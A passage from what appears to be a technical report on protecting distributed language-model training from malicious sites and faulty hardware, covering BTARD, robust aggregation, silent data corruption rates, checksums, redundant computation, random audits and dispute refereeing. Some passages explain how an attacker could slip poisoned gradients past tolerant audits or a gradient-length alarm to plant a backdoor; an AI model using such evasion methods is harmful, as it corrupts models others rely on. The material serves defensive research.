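Gorbunov and colleagues designed BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce) to catch this. It assumes that all the machines have the same training data and that fewer than half are malicious. A training step works as follows:

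1. Each machine computes its gradient on data chosen by a random seed that everyone knows. It broadcasts a hash of each slice, a short fingerprint that commits it to those exact numbers.
2. The machines exchange slices. Each one combines its slice with centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
3. The machines then draw a random number together. Each broadcasts a hash of a secret random string, and they reveal the strings only after all the hashes have arrived. Combining the strings gives a number that no machine could have chosen.
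4. They use this number to pick a random direction $z$ and check every combined slice along it.
5. The same number decides which machines will act as validators. A validator skips its next gradient and recomputes another machine's last one instead.
6. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the machines recompute the disputed gradient. They expel the accused machine if it was wrong and the accuser if it wasn't.

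The check in step 4 uses a property of centered clipping. When the rule has run until its output $x$ stops changing, the clipped differences cancel out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - x)\,\min\left(1, \frac{r}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right) = 0$$

Here $g_i$ is machine $i$'s version of the slice and $r$ is the clipping radius. Only the aggregator has all the $g_i$, and sending them around would bring back the traffic that slicing saved. So each machine computes its own term, takes its inner product with $z$ and broadcasts that single number, and the numbers must add up to zero.

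Suppose three machines send (1, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 4), and the radius is too large to clip anything. The correct output is the average, (2, 2). Each machine subtracts the aggregator's result from its own vector and broadcasts the dot product of the difference with $z$. With $z = (1, -1)$, the machines broadcast −1, 3 and −2, which add up to 0. If the aggregator returns (2, 5) instead, they broadcast 2, 6 and 1, which add up to 9. A false result passes only if its error is perpendicular to $z$, and the aggregator had to commit to the result before anyone knew $z$.

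But malicious machines can also misreport their own inner products to bring the sum back to zero. An aggregator's own slice is part of the sum, so it could try this alone. Validators are meant to catch such lies by recomputing the inner products along with the gradient, so the random-direction check doesn't replace recomputation. Validators also compare hashes, so a recomputed gradient has to match the original bit for bit.

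The extra traffic per machine grows with the square of the number of machines and doesn't depend on the size of the model. Gorbunov and colleagues measured the other overhead while pretraining ALBERT-large on 16 cloud machines, each with one NVIDIA T4, an older GPU. An average training step took 28.6 seconds. Centered clipping took up to 0.6 seconds per step on a CPU, and up to 0.9 seconds during an attack, when it needed more iterations to converge. On a GPU it took less than a tenth of a second. One of the 16 machines was validating at any time, which used 6 percent of the computing power. Without an attack, the loss was at most 1.3 percent higher than with a plain all-reduce.

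They repeated the experiment with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. The honest machines expelled all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. They tested two fairly crude attacks, running each once. They left "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation out of the ALBERT experiments because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step. On CIFAR-10, reliable recovery from "A Little Is Enough" required two validators out of 16, or an eighth of the computing power.

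### Finding a median from sums

The sites can also find the median with all-reduce, using binary search. They agree on a trial value, and each site sends 1 if its own number is at or below that value and 0 otherwise. From the total, they can tell whether the median is higher or lower than the trial value, so they halve the range and try again.

If the sites' values for one parameter are −10, 0.9, 1.0, 1.08 and 1.2, the sites can search for the median between −2 and 2. They first count the values at or below the midpoint, 0. There is only one, which is less than a majority, so the median is higher. Three values are at or below the next midpoint, 1, so the median is at most 1. Each round halves the range, which is about 0.004 wide after ten rounds. The sites do this for all the parameters at once.

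No site has to store another site's update. With five sites, each count fits in 3 bits, so ten rounds move 30 bits per parameter around the ring instead of the usual 16. With 10,000 workers, each count needs 14 bits, and the traffic is almost nine times the usual amount. A bad site can change each count by only one if it sends a 0 or a 1. But in an ordinary ring it could add any number to the partial count, so the sites would still need a way to check that each contribution is a 0 or a 1.

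*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses this search to let up to a million participants compute a median without revealing their updates. Participants split their bits into random-looking shares and send them to small committees. The committees check that each hidden value is 0 or 1, add up the counts and pass the totals up a tree. The method tolerates just under a quarter of participants being malicious.

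Keeping participants' updates private takes a lot of traffic. Touat and colleagues calculate that, with 10 percent of participants malicious, finding the median of a single parameter would require the busiest participant to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a group of 1,000 and about 2 terabytes in a group of a million. The method still needs up to 722 times less traffic per participant than having one committee do all the work. A company that owns all its sites has no reason to hide their updates from one another, so it could use the counting search without most of this cryptography.

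### What other systems measured

Early systems had larger overheads than BTARD. AggregaThor, built around the TensorFlow training software in 2019, had an overhead of 19 percent for weaker protection and 43 percent for stronger protection. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (2019) reports an overhead of about 32 percent for a system in which some of the servers that combine the updates may also be malicious. By comparison, authentication tags add about 1 percent to the traffic.

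*Garfield* (2020) compared several arrangements of workers and servers and found that communication slowed training more than the robust rules did. Tolerating malicious servers also added more overhead than tolerating malicious workers. Both findings fit the arithmetic above, because these systems send full updates to more machines.

RandEigen speeds up the search for the line of greatest variance by first using random projection to shrink each update to a much shorter list of numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then removes updates at random, favoring those farthest out along the line, and repeats the search until the variance stops falling, so operators don't have to choose a threshold in advance.

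*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* tested RandEigen on image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters and 100 workers, and on BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, with 20 workers. Without an attack, RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds to combine the updates for the classifiers and 1.6 seconds for BERT. A plain average took about a hundredth of a second, and older methods with similar guarantees took 35 to 38 seconds. Accuracy without an attack fell by at most 2 percentage points.

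These timings are a poor guide to larger models because the BERT test took less time than the classifier test despite involving about 100 times as many numbers, which doesn't fit a running time proportional to $nd$. The proof assumes that fewer than one worker in 12 is bad, so it doesn't cover one bad site out of five, although the method worked in tests with 20 percent of workers malicious.

Random projection wouldn't even save time with so few sites. With the paper's settings, the short version of a trillion-parameter update has about 2,800 entries, each of which depends on all trillion parameters. Computing the inner products between the full updates takes less arithmetic than projecting them unless there are more than about 5,500 workers.

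### Sending fewer numbers

All these costs shrink if the workers send less. Zero-order methods go furthest. The workers use a shared random seed to generate the same direction $z$, and each one measures how its loss changes along it:

$$s_i = \frac{L_i(\theta + hz) - L_i(\theta - hz)}{2h}$$

where $h$ is a small step. Worker $i$ sends only the number $s_i$. The server combines these numbers with a robust rule into a single value $s$, and everyone updates the weights by $-\eta s z$. Krum then compares single numbers instead of vectors with a trillion entries.

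Egger, Bakshi and Bitar report stable fine-tuning with only a few numbers sent per round (*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Scalable Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*). Egger and Bitar (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, to tell positive from negative film reviews (*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*). Krum and Multi-Krum with nearest-neighbor mixing both reached good accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

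This is unlikely to work for pretraining. On average, a random direction captures only $1/d$ of the squared length of the gradient, so each round reveals very little about how to improve the model. Fine-tuning can succeed anyway because a pretrained model needs only small changes.

Low-rank updates are a less extreme option for fine-tuning. The original weights stay fixed, and workers train two thin matrices for each large one, then add their product to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, workers send 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models this way, using a neural network trained to detect and suppress bad updates.

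In pretraining, workers can compress their updates. The participants in *Covenant-72B* (2026) compressed their outer gradients more than 146-fold. If a trillion-parameter update shrank from 2 terabytes by the same factor, each of five sites could send its update to all the others in about a minute and a half at 5 Gbps, which would make gathering every update practical.

However, this much compression can make the median useless. Sending 2 bits per entry instead of 16 or 32 saves a factor of 8 or 16, so the rest of the compression has to come mostly from leaving entries out. If fewer than half of the sites send a value for some parameter, the median for that parameter is zero and the parameter doesn't change.

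### The largest models so far

*Covenant-72B* describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that untrusted participants pretrained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely, and the model was competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. *Agora* describes a smaller open run that produced the 8-billion-parameter Pluralis-8B. These runs are evidence that strangers can train a large model together, but they weren't controlled tests of how well the median, Krum or centered clipping resists an attack.

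The published tests of robust rules used much smaller models. The largest test with full updates appears to be the fine-tuning of BERT, which has 134 million parameters, with RandEigen. Li, Cai and colleagues' defense protected Llama-3.2 models, the smallest of which has about a billion parameters, but it handled only low-rank updates. In pretraining, the robust version of Muon was tested on models with up to 38 million parameters.

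No frontier lab appears to have reported using a Byzantine-robust rule. Google's and NVIDIA's accounts of their multi-site runs describe sums and averages. A likely reason is that a company with four sites could lose a quarter of its computation in every round to guard against an attack that nobody has yet reported. The arithmetic itself is unlikely to deter these companies, because it takes very little compute with so few sites.

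## How often does faulty hardware corrupt updates without an attacker?

The best recent measurements suggest that faulty hardware corrupts a calculation about once a week in a training run on 10,000 GPUs. Most of these incidents are called silent data corruption, because the hardware returns a wrong result without a crash, error signal or other visible failure. So even a company that doesn't expect an attack has to deal with bad updates, and it might hope that a robust aggregation rule would handle them too.

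### How a chip can be wrong without raising an error

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes of lasting faults. Some chips leave the factory with defects that tests missed, some have weak spots that fail early in use, and others wear out as current and heat change their transistors and wires.

A worn circuit may still work, but more slowly. A chip does arithmetic in steps timed by a clock, and each signal has to arrive before the next tick. A slightly slow signal may arrive in time at one voltage but too late at another, and when it is late, the circuit stores the wrong bit. The fault therefore comes and goes with the chip's workload and temperature.

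Whether a faulty chip makes an error can also depend on the numbers it processes. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they scaled the inputs up or down, the errors appeared only within certain ranges.

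Data center chips protect their memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits with each number and uses them to detect and repair bits that change in storage. As *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains, ECC doesn't catch errors made in the arithmetic circuits. If a faulty multiplier computes 2 × 3 = 7, the memory creates check bits that match the 7 and preserves the wrong answer. ECC can also miss errors in memory. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a single bit of a number changed in a GPU's memory, and ECC reported no error.

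Silent errors from faulty hardware became widely known in 2021 through reports about CPUs. Google traced them to manufacturing defects in individual processor cores and found more of them than software engineers expected. Meta reported corruption across its fleet in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*.

### Rates in large training runs

Meta blamed silent data corruption for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). Those six were 1.4 percent of all unplanned interruptions. Google estimated that silent data corruption would affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two.

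Meta's figure probably misses many cases, because it covers only corruption that stopped the run. Lei and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, checked calculations during training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents led to a visible failure, such as a loss that was "not a number".

| Run or fleet | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
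| Llama 3 405B | Interruptions blamed on silent corruption | One every 9 days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| First Gemini models | Estimated events affecting training | One every 1–2 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 | Steps with confirmed hardware corruption | About 0.015% of steps |
| ByteDance's training jobs | Confirmed incidents, mostly with no visible failure | One per 1.9 million GPU-hours |

At ByteDance's rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, and one on 100,000 GPUs about every 19 hours. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the study to five in the second, as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

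Testing new hardware doesn't catch every fault. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and 40 percent after about a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, they usually became more frequent. ECC error counts, temperatures and clock speeds didn't predict the faults.

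The defective GPUs also failed at very different rates. When engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others about once in 100 million tries. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. At least six had a sudden jump in loss, at different steps, while others ran normally. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

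### Training on servers known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent corruption. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using a compiler that fixed the order of every calculation. Healthy servers gave exactly the same results as one another, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware. They ran three kinds of experiment:

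1. **Parts of a layer.** They compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block, the two main parts of a language model's layers. After each comparison they replaced the faulty server's numbers with the correct ones, so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 servers made errors, often in bursts. On the worst server, 2.9 percent of the values from the attention blocks were wrong. On another, the only errors were in one type of calculation, at a rate of about one value in 135 trillion. Some wrong values were off by hundreds of times the correct value.
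2. **Gradients.** They let errors build up within a training step, compared the gradients, and then reset the faulty server's weights. The largest error on any server was 5.1 percent of the true gradient's length. On 12 of the 15, it never exceeded 2 percent.
3. **Whole training periods.** They let errors build up from step to step. In pretraining, the loss curves looked identical to those of the healthy server, but the weights drifted away from the correct ones. On most servers they drifted at a similar speed, regardless of how often the server made errors. Ma and colleagues think that an error only starts the drift, and that training itself then carries the two models along different paths.

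Training that takes a different path doesn't necessarily produce a worse model. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on six question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. The models' answers differed no more than they did when the researchers shuffled the training data differently. But on one task, a faulty server's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and its model scored zero, compared with 91 percent for the healthy server's.

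*Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is. A test on a small, stable model may therefore underestimate the risk to a run that is already close to diverging.

Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on a single faulty server, which exaggerates the effect of a fault, since that server would do perhaps a thousandth of the work in a large run. But stopping to compare numbers reduced the load on the servers, which seems to have made errors rarer. One server rarely made errors in the first experiment but made them at every step in the second, which had fewer interruptions.

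### What the wrong numbers look like

Real faulty servers are scarce, and researchers can't choose where the fault lies, so Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data center GPU down to its individual logic gates. In each run, they forced one point in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small programs, and compared the output with that of a fault-free GPU. The simulations took more than three million hours of computing. They produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, with 600 million wrong values, and 28,000 cases in which the program hung or the hardware reported an error.

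About half of the wrong values (50.7 percent) were zero, 48.3 percent were ordinary but incorrect numbers, and only 1 percent were infinite or "not a number" (NaN). Training software commonly checks for infinite and NaN values, so it would directly detect very few of the wrong values. It may catch a larger share of incidents, because one such value can spread through later calculations until the loss itself is NaN. Zeros may also be less common in real training. Many appeared because a fault prevented the GPU from writing its result to output memory, which started out filled with zeros in these tests. In a real run, that memory might hold old data.

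In floating-point numbers, the exponent bits set the rough size and the mantissa bits set the precise value. The simulated faults mostly changed the less significant mantissa bits and changed the exponent least, so many errors were small. The faults also tended to change several bits at once. Single-bit changes made up less than 40 percent of the ordinary wrong numbers, compared with 72 to 98 percent in an earlier study of CPUs. Many fault-tolerance experiments flip one random bit at a time, so they imitate a faulty GPU poorly.

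Wrong values often appeared at regular intervals, such as every fourth or sixteenth number, because a GPU sends many numbers through the same circuit. Lei and colleagues also saw this on a real GPU, where one faulty matrix unit corrupted groups of four neighboring values at regular distances across the output.

Tyagi and colleagues used error patterns from a similar simulation in 7,664 training runs. The models withstood rare faults, but faults in some circuits made training diverge even at moderate rates. The outcome also depended on the number format.

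### Small errors that do lasting damage

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the errors with the largest immediate effect on the loss aren't always the most harmful. They trained two language models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, and corrupted 100,000 values in one part of a layer in 1 percent of the steps. They recorded the largest rise in the loss during training and how much of it remained at the end.

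The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the vectors that the attention mechanism compares to decide how much each word should draw on every other word. These errors barely changed the loss at first, because later steps in the calculation dampened them. But the model was learning from the wrong words, and it ended up with the largest remaining loss. Errors in the values (the information that attention passes along) and in the feed-forward blocks made the loss jump, but clean training steps mostly repaired the damage. An alarm on the loss would therefore tend to detect the less harmful errors.

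For gradients, by contrast, the damage was similar wherever the error occurred but depended on the size of the values. In the common bfloat16 format, a value of $2^{-20}$, or about one millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011. Changing the fourth of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. If the software first multiplies every gradient by $2^{15}$, the exponent bits become 01111010. Changing the same bit then turns a 1 into a 0 and divides the value by 65,536, which does much less harm. The software divides the gradients by $2^{15}$ before it updates the weights, to undo the scaling.

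TrainSDC combines this scaling with two checks. The first computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. The second measures how much the signal grows in selected layers and compares each worker's growth with the median of the others. If either check fails, TrainSDC repeats the training step.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, using six GPUs. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training diverged, while protected training finished with perplexity about 0.17 higher than in a fault-free run. With ten corrupted values per fault, perplexity rose by 4.0 and 5.4 without protection and hardly changed with it. The method slowed training by 1.65 percent on the larger model and 6.76 percent on the smaller one.

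These results probably overstate the protection against real defects. Xia and colleagues assumed that each fault happens once and switched the faults off whenever the method repeated a step. All the faults Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU, so a repeated calculation could go wrong again, perhaps in the same way. Xia and colleagues' test also flipped four random bits in each value, which changes the exponent more often than the faults in Tung and colleagues' simulation did.

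### Faults compared with attacks

The Byzantine model covers faulty chips as well as attackers, but it assumes the worst possible message, and hardware errors aren't chosen to do the most harm. A random change to 12 billion parameters has only about 1/110,000 of its length along any given direction, such as one that would plant a particular backdoor.

Like an attacker, a faulty chip can keep sending bad results for a long time. Lei and colleagues restarted a faulty GPU and it then passed every test, but the fault returned a month later. A chip that often makes the same mistake can push some parameters in a constant direction, much as the attacker does in "A Little Is Enough".

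Authentication tags don't detect these errors because the errors happen before tagging. Better link protection wouldn't help much either, since Lei and colleagues found corruption in computation and memory but none in communication. They attribute its absence there to the many error checks that networks already have.

Each site sums its gradients before sending an update, so a hardware error in one gradient is already mixed into the update when it leaves the site. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update that all workers apply.

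### Would a robust rule across sites notice?

A robust rule across sites would miss most of the errors that Ma and colleagues measured. Suppose a site averages the gradients of 1,000 servers, and one of them has an error $e$. The site's gradient $g$ then changes by only $e/1000$. If honest sites' gradients typically differ by 10 percent of their length, the error stands out only when

$$\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{1000} > 0.1\,\lVert g\rVert, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lVert e\rVert > 100\,\lVert g\rVert$$

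The largest error in Ma and colleagues' gradient experiment was 0.051 times the gradient's length, about 2,000 times too small for the rule to detect. Applying the rule to individual servers inside the site would avoid diluting the error, but the error would probably still go undetected. Each server computes its gradient on a small batch, and honest gradients from small batches usually differ by far more than 5 percent.

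A robust aggregation rule can catch a fault that makes a site's gradient enormous, but so can a simple limit on the gradient's length. The median, unlike Krum, can also catch a single entry that is far too large in a gradient of normal length.

In DiLoCo, even a huge gradient error at one site may be undetectable from the others. Each site runs Adam locally, which limits how far one extreme value can move a parameter to about six times the learning rate. A parameter can move much further than that in 500 ordinary steps, so the resulting outer gradient looks normal. However, a fault that corrupts the stored weights, or the subtraction that produces the outer gradient, bypasses Adam and can reach the other sites at full size.

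Faults can also violate the assumption that at most $f$ sites are bad. ByteDance found one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a site with 20,000 GPUs would acquire a new one about every six days. If engineers took a week to find each one, each site would have at least one faulty GPU about 70 percent of the time. A run with five sites would then usually have at least three bad sites, and the median can tolerate only two. The run would probably survive, because these GPUs make errors only occasionally and most of the errors are small, but the median's guarantee would no longer apply. If engineers found each faulty GPU within an hour, two or more of the five sites would be bad at once only about 0.05 percent of the time.

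Software bugs can break the assumption completely. One incident that Lei and colleagues first took for a hardware fault turned out to be a bug that made a program write outside its own memory. The sites normally all run the same software, so a bug like this could corrupt most of their updates in the same way, and a robust rule would then follow the corrupted majority.

The machine that applies the aggregation rule can also be faulty. Decoupled DiLoCo's syncer runs on CPUs. Google and Meta warned about faulty CPUs in 2021, and Zheng and colleagues occasionally traced corruption in training to them. If the syncer's CPU miscalculates the merged weights, every learner installs the error, even if all the sites sent correct updates.

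## Can recomputation or comparing copies catch a corrupted update?

Another machine can repeat any part of a training run, so engineers can check an update directly instead of judging it by its distance from other updates. Repeating the whole run would at least double the computation. Checks that need less computation repeat only part of the run, or repeat it only when something looks wrong.

| Check | Extra computation | What gets past it |
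|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes of the weights | Very little | An error that reaches every copy |
| Alarms that trigger a recomputed step | About 1% | Errors that leave the monitored numbers normal |
| Checksums inside matrix multiplication | About 1% | Errors elsewhere, and tampering with correct results |
| Recomputing a random 1% of updates | 1% | Most attacks that need only a few updates |
| Computing everything twice | 100% | The same error in both copies |
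| Computing everything three times and voting | 200% | Two bad workers that agree with each other |

### Comparing hashes of the weights

When sites exchange gradients at every step, their copies of the model should match bit for bit. To check this, each site can send the others a 32-byte hash of its weights and optimizer state. If two hashes differ, the copies have diverged. With two sites, engineers can't tell from the hashes which copy is wrong, but with three, the copy that differs from the other two is probably the wrong one.

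This check catches an attacker who edits the weights at one site, a chip that corrupts stored weights, and a message altered while an all-reduce distributes the finished totals. It also catches a syncer that sends different weights to different learners. But if one site contributes a bad gradient, every site averages it in and installs the same wrong weights, so the hashes match. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* makes this objection to an earlier proposal for comparing hashes. The check also misses a syncer that sends the same bad weights to every learner, because those hashes match too.

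In DiLoCo, the sites' weights differ by design between exchanges, so engineers can compare them only right after a merge. By then, an edit at one site may already have spread to every site.

Hashing is fast. In *Verde*, a paper on verifying outsourced training, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model in about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, hashing a trillion-parameter model would take about half an hour on one processor, or about two seconds if split across 1,000 processors.

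### Alarms that trigger a recomputed step

To catch a bad gradient before it changes the model, engineers can watch for sudden jumps and repeat any suspicious step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, track $R_t$, the typical size of the optimizer's change to the weights at step $t$, in whichever group of parameters changes most. They raise an alarm if

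$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average jump in $R_t$ early in training, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient's length since the previous step, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, a rise of 1 in the gradient's length puts the threshold at $20\mu$, and a rise of 100 lowers it to $2\mu$.

They also raise an alarm if the gradient's length is infinite or "not a number". Clipping hides an infinite length, because dividing by it turns the gradient into zeros. In a run with many sites, that would discard every site's work for the step, and the weights would move only on momentum from earlier steps.

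They trained three Llama models for 10,000 steps on a single GPU. About once every 100 steps, they began flipping a bit in the matrix multiplications that compute gradients, and kept doing so for one to five steps. The table gives the final loss.

| Parameters | No faults | Faults | Faults, with recomputed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
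| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without protection, the faults set the models back 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The alarm slowed training by about 1 percent or less and never went off in the fault-free runs. The test favored the method, though. It used the faults that did the most damage, which are also the easiest to notice, and switched them off during the recomputed step.

Real faults often disappear on a second try. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. It's still safer to repeat the step on a different GPU, because the error could recur on the same one.

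An attacker can avoid this alarm by sending a malicious gradient of ordinary length. If the gradient's length doesn't rise, $\Delta G_t$ is zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so the gradient passes whatever its direction.

Google used a similar method for *Gemini 2.5*. Its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums from each chip to find the source of an error. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware fault. The rest were false alarms, but repeating those steps took almost no extra compute. Engineers usually found a faulty chip within a few minutes, whereas in earlier runs it could take many hours.

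### Checksums inside matrix multiplication

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which has a cheap built-in test. If $C = AB$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The left side adds up each row of the result. The right side reaches the same sums without using $C$. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

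The rows of the result add up to 41 and 93. The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying $A$ by the column vector of those two sums also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip returns 23 instead of 22, the first row of the result adds up to 42, which doesn't match the expected 41. For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the test adds about 0.05 percent to the arithmetic, although reading the numbers again takes extra time.

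GPUs typically round each result to 16 bits, and over a long row the rounding errors can hide a real fault from this test. The GPU adds up the products in 32 bits and rounds only at the end, so Lei and colleagues compute the checksum before the rounding. If the two sums still differ too much, their system saves the relevant rows and repeats that part of the calculation later, while the GPU is waiting for data.

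The same system also checks work that training already does twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them when it needs them for the gradient. The two versions should be identical, so the system compares short fingerprints of them. Together, the system's checks slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86 percent. After engineers installed the system, other methods found only one corruption that it had missed.

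Checksums don't work for operations such as exponentials. This is a serious limitation because Zheng and colleagues found that the GPU circuits for complex mathematical functions failed more often than those for matrix multiplication. Checksums also can't detect an attacker who changes a gradient after it has been computed correctly.

### Several workers, one batch

Computing everything twice covers all of these operations. Xia and colleagues mention SpareTrain, which reduces the overhead by using idle GPU time and the recomputation that training already does. Two copies are enough to detect an error, but identifying the correct result requires a third copy.

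Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, compare several ways to assign the copies. In DRACO, the server gives each piece of the batch to $r$ workers and takes a vote. To recover exactly the gradient that honest workers would have produced, despite $f$ bad workers, it needs

$$r \ge 2f+1$$

Tolerating one bad worker therefore takes three copies, and the run does only a third of the useful work it could have done.

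DETOX uses fewer copies. It votes within small groups and then applies a robust rule to the winners. Its guarantee assumes that the bad workers are in random positions and make up less than one in 40. If two attackers land in the same group of three, they control that group's vote.

The Aspis method mixes the groups so that every worker shares a group with every other worker. With seven workers and three copies, it splits the batch into 35 pieces, one for each possible group of three. If three workers are bad, an honest worker can disagree with at most three others, so any worker that disagrees with four or more must be bad.

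Attackers can still stay under this limit. They have a majority in 13 of the 35 groups, but corrupting all 13 pieces would make each attacker disagree with all four honest workers. If they avoid disagreeing with one of the four, they can corrupt 10 pieces without exposing themselves. A variant called Aspis+ needs only seven pieces and reshuffles the groups every round. In experiments where the attackers were chosen at random and colluded only to a limited extent, Aspis+ identified all of them within about five rounds.

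All three methods rely on a trustworthy server. With three sites, DRACO would make every site process the same data, so the company would get the training speed of one site. Running each computation twice and using a trusted machine to settle disagreements would take less compute.

### Auditing a random sample

An operator who can't afford two copies of everything can recompute a random fraction $p$ of the updates. If an attacker corrupts $k$ updates, the chance of catching at least one is

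$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Corrupted updates | Chance of detection when auditing 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 128 | 72% |
| 300 | 95% |

Audits therefore work well against attackers who must tamper repeatedly, as in "A Little Is Enough", but poorly against model replacement, which may need only one update. If the comparison is exact, an attacker who spreads 250 poisoned documents over 250 updates has a 92 percent chance of getting caught, compared with 1 percent for an attacker who puts them all into one update.

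Operators have few updates to sample with DiLoCo. Over the 128 exchanges of the main DiLoCo experiment, an attacker who corrupted one site's update every time would still have a 28 percent chance of escaping detection. To have a 95 percent chance of catching an attacker who corrupts only ten updates, operators would have to audit 26 percent of all updates.

Each site should commit to its update by sending a hash before the auditor chooses which updates to check, as in BTARD. Otherwise an attacker could behave honestly whenever an audit was due. The auditor also needs the exact starting weights, data and random seeds, and should use hardware outside the suspected site.

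### Why honest results differ

Votes and audits work only if honest machines produce the same answer, and by default they often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds each sum back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of circuits, and different GPU models split them differently.

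Engineers can force additions to run in a fixed order. Zheng and colleagues report that doing so on ByteDance's own cluster changed step times by less than 0.01 percent. Getting identical results from different kinds of GPU slows training much more. Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every GPU. It made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67 percent longer on an A100 GPU and 374 percent longer on an older T4. The published version works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, so it couldn't yet reproduce an update from a whole site.

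In an alternative by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, the first machine calculates in higher precision, rounds the results, and records how it rounded the borderline cases. The auditor then uses the record to round those cases the same way. Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the record takes up 18 megabytes per step for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method fails if the machines' results differ by more than the extra precision can absorb.

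The easiest solution is to accept small differences, but an attacker can then make changes small enough to be accepted. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4 percent, so an operator might accept any update within 1 percent of the recomputed one. In a batch of 10,000 documents with equally long gradients, each gradient is 0.01 percent as long as their sum if they all point the same way, and 1 percent as long if they are perpendicular to each other. An attacker could therefore add the gradient of one poisoned document at every step and pass every audit. After 250 steps, they would have added the gradients of 250 poisoned documents, as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

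A company that wants exact audits should therefore keep some spare chips of every type it trains on, and have each auditor use the same type as the site it checks.

### Settling a dispute with a referee

If two machines claim different results for the same training run, a referee can find out which is wrong without repeating the run. Verde does this by searching for the first point where they disagree. For a run of 8,000 steps:

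1. Each machine saves a checkpoint every 400 steps and sends the referee the hashes of all 20.
2. The referee finds the first pair that differs. The error must lie in the 400 steps before it.
3. Both machines repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps, then repeat the disputed 20 and send one for every step. This leaves a single disputed step.
4. Within that step, they send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as each matrix multiplication.
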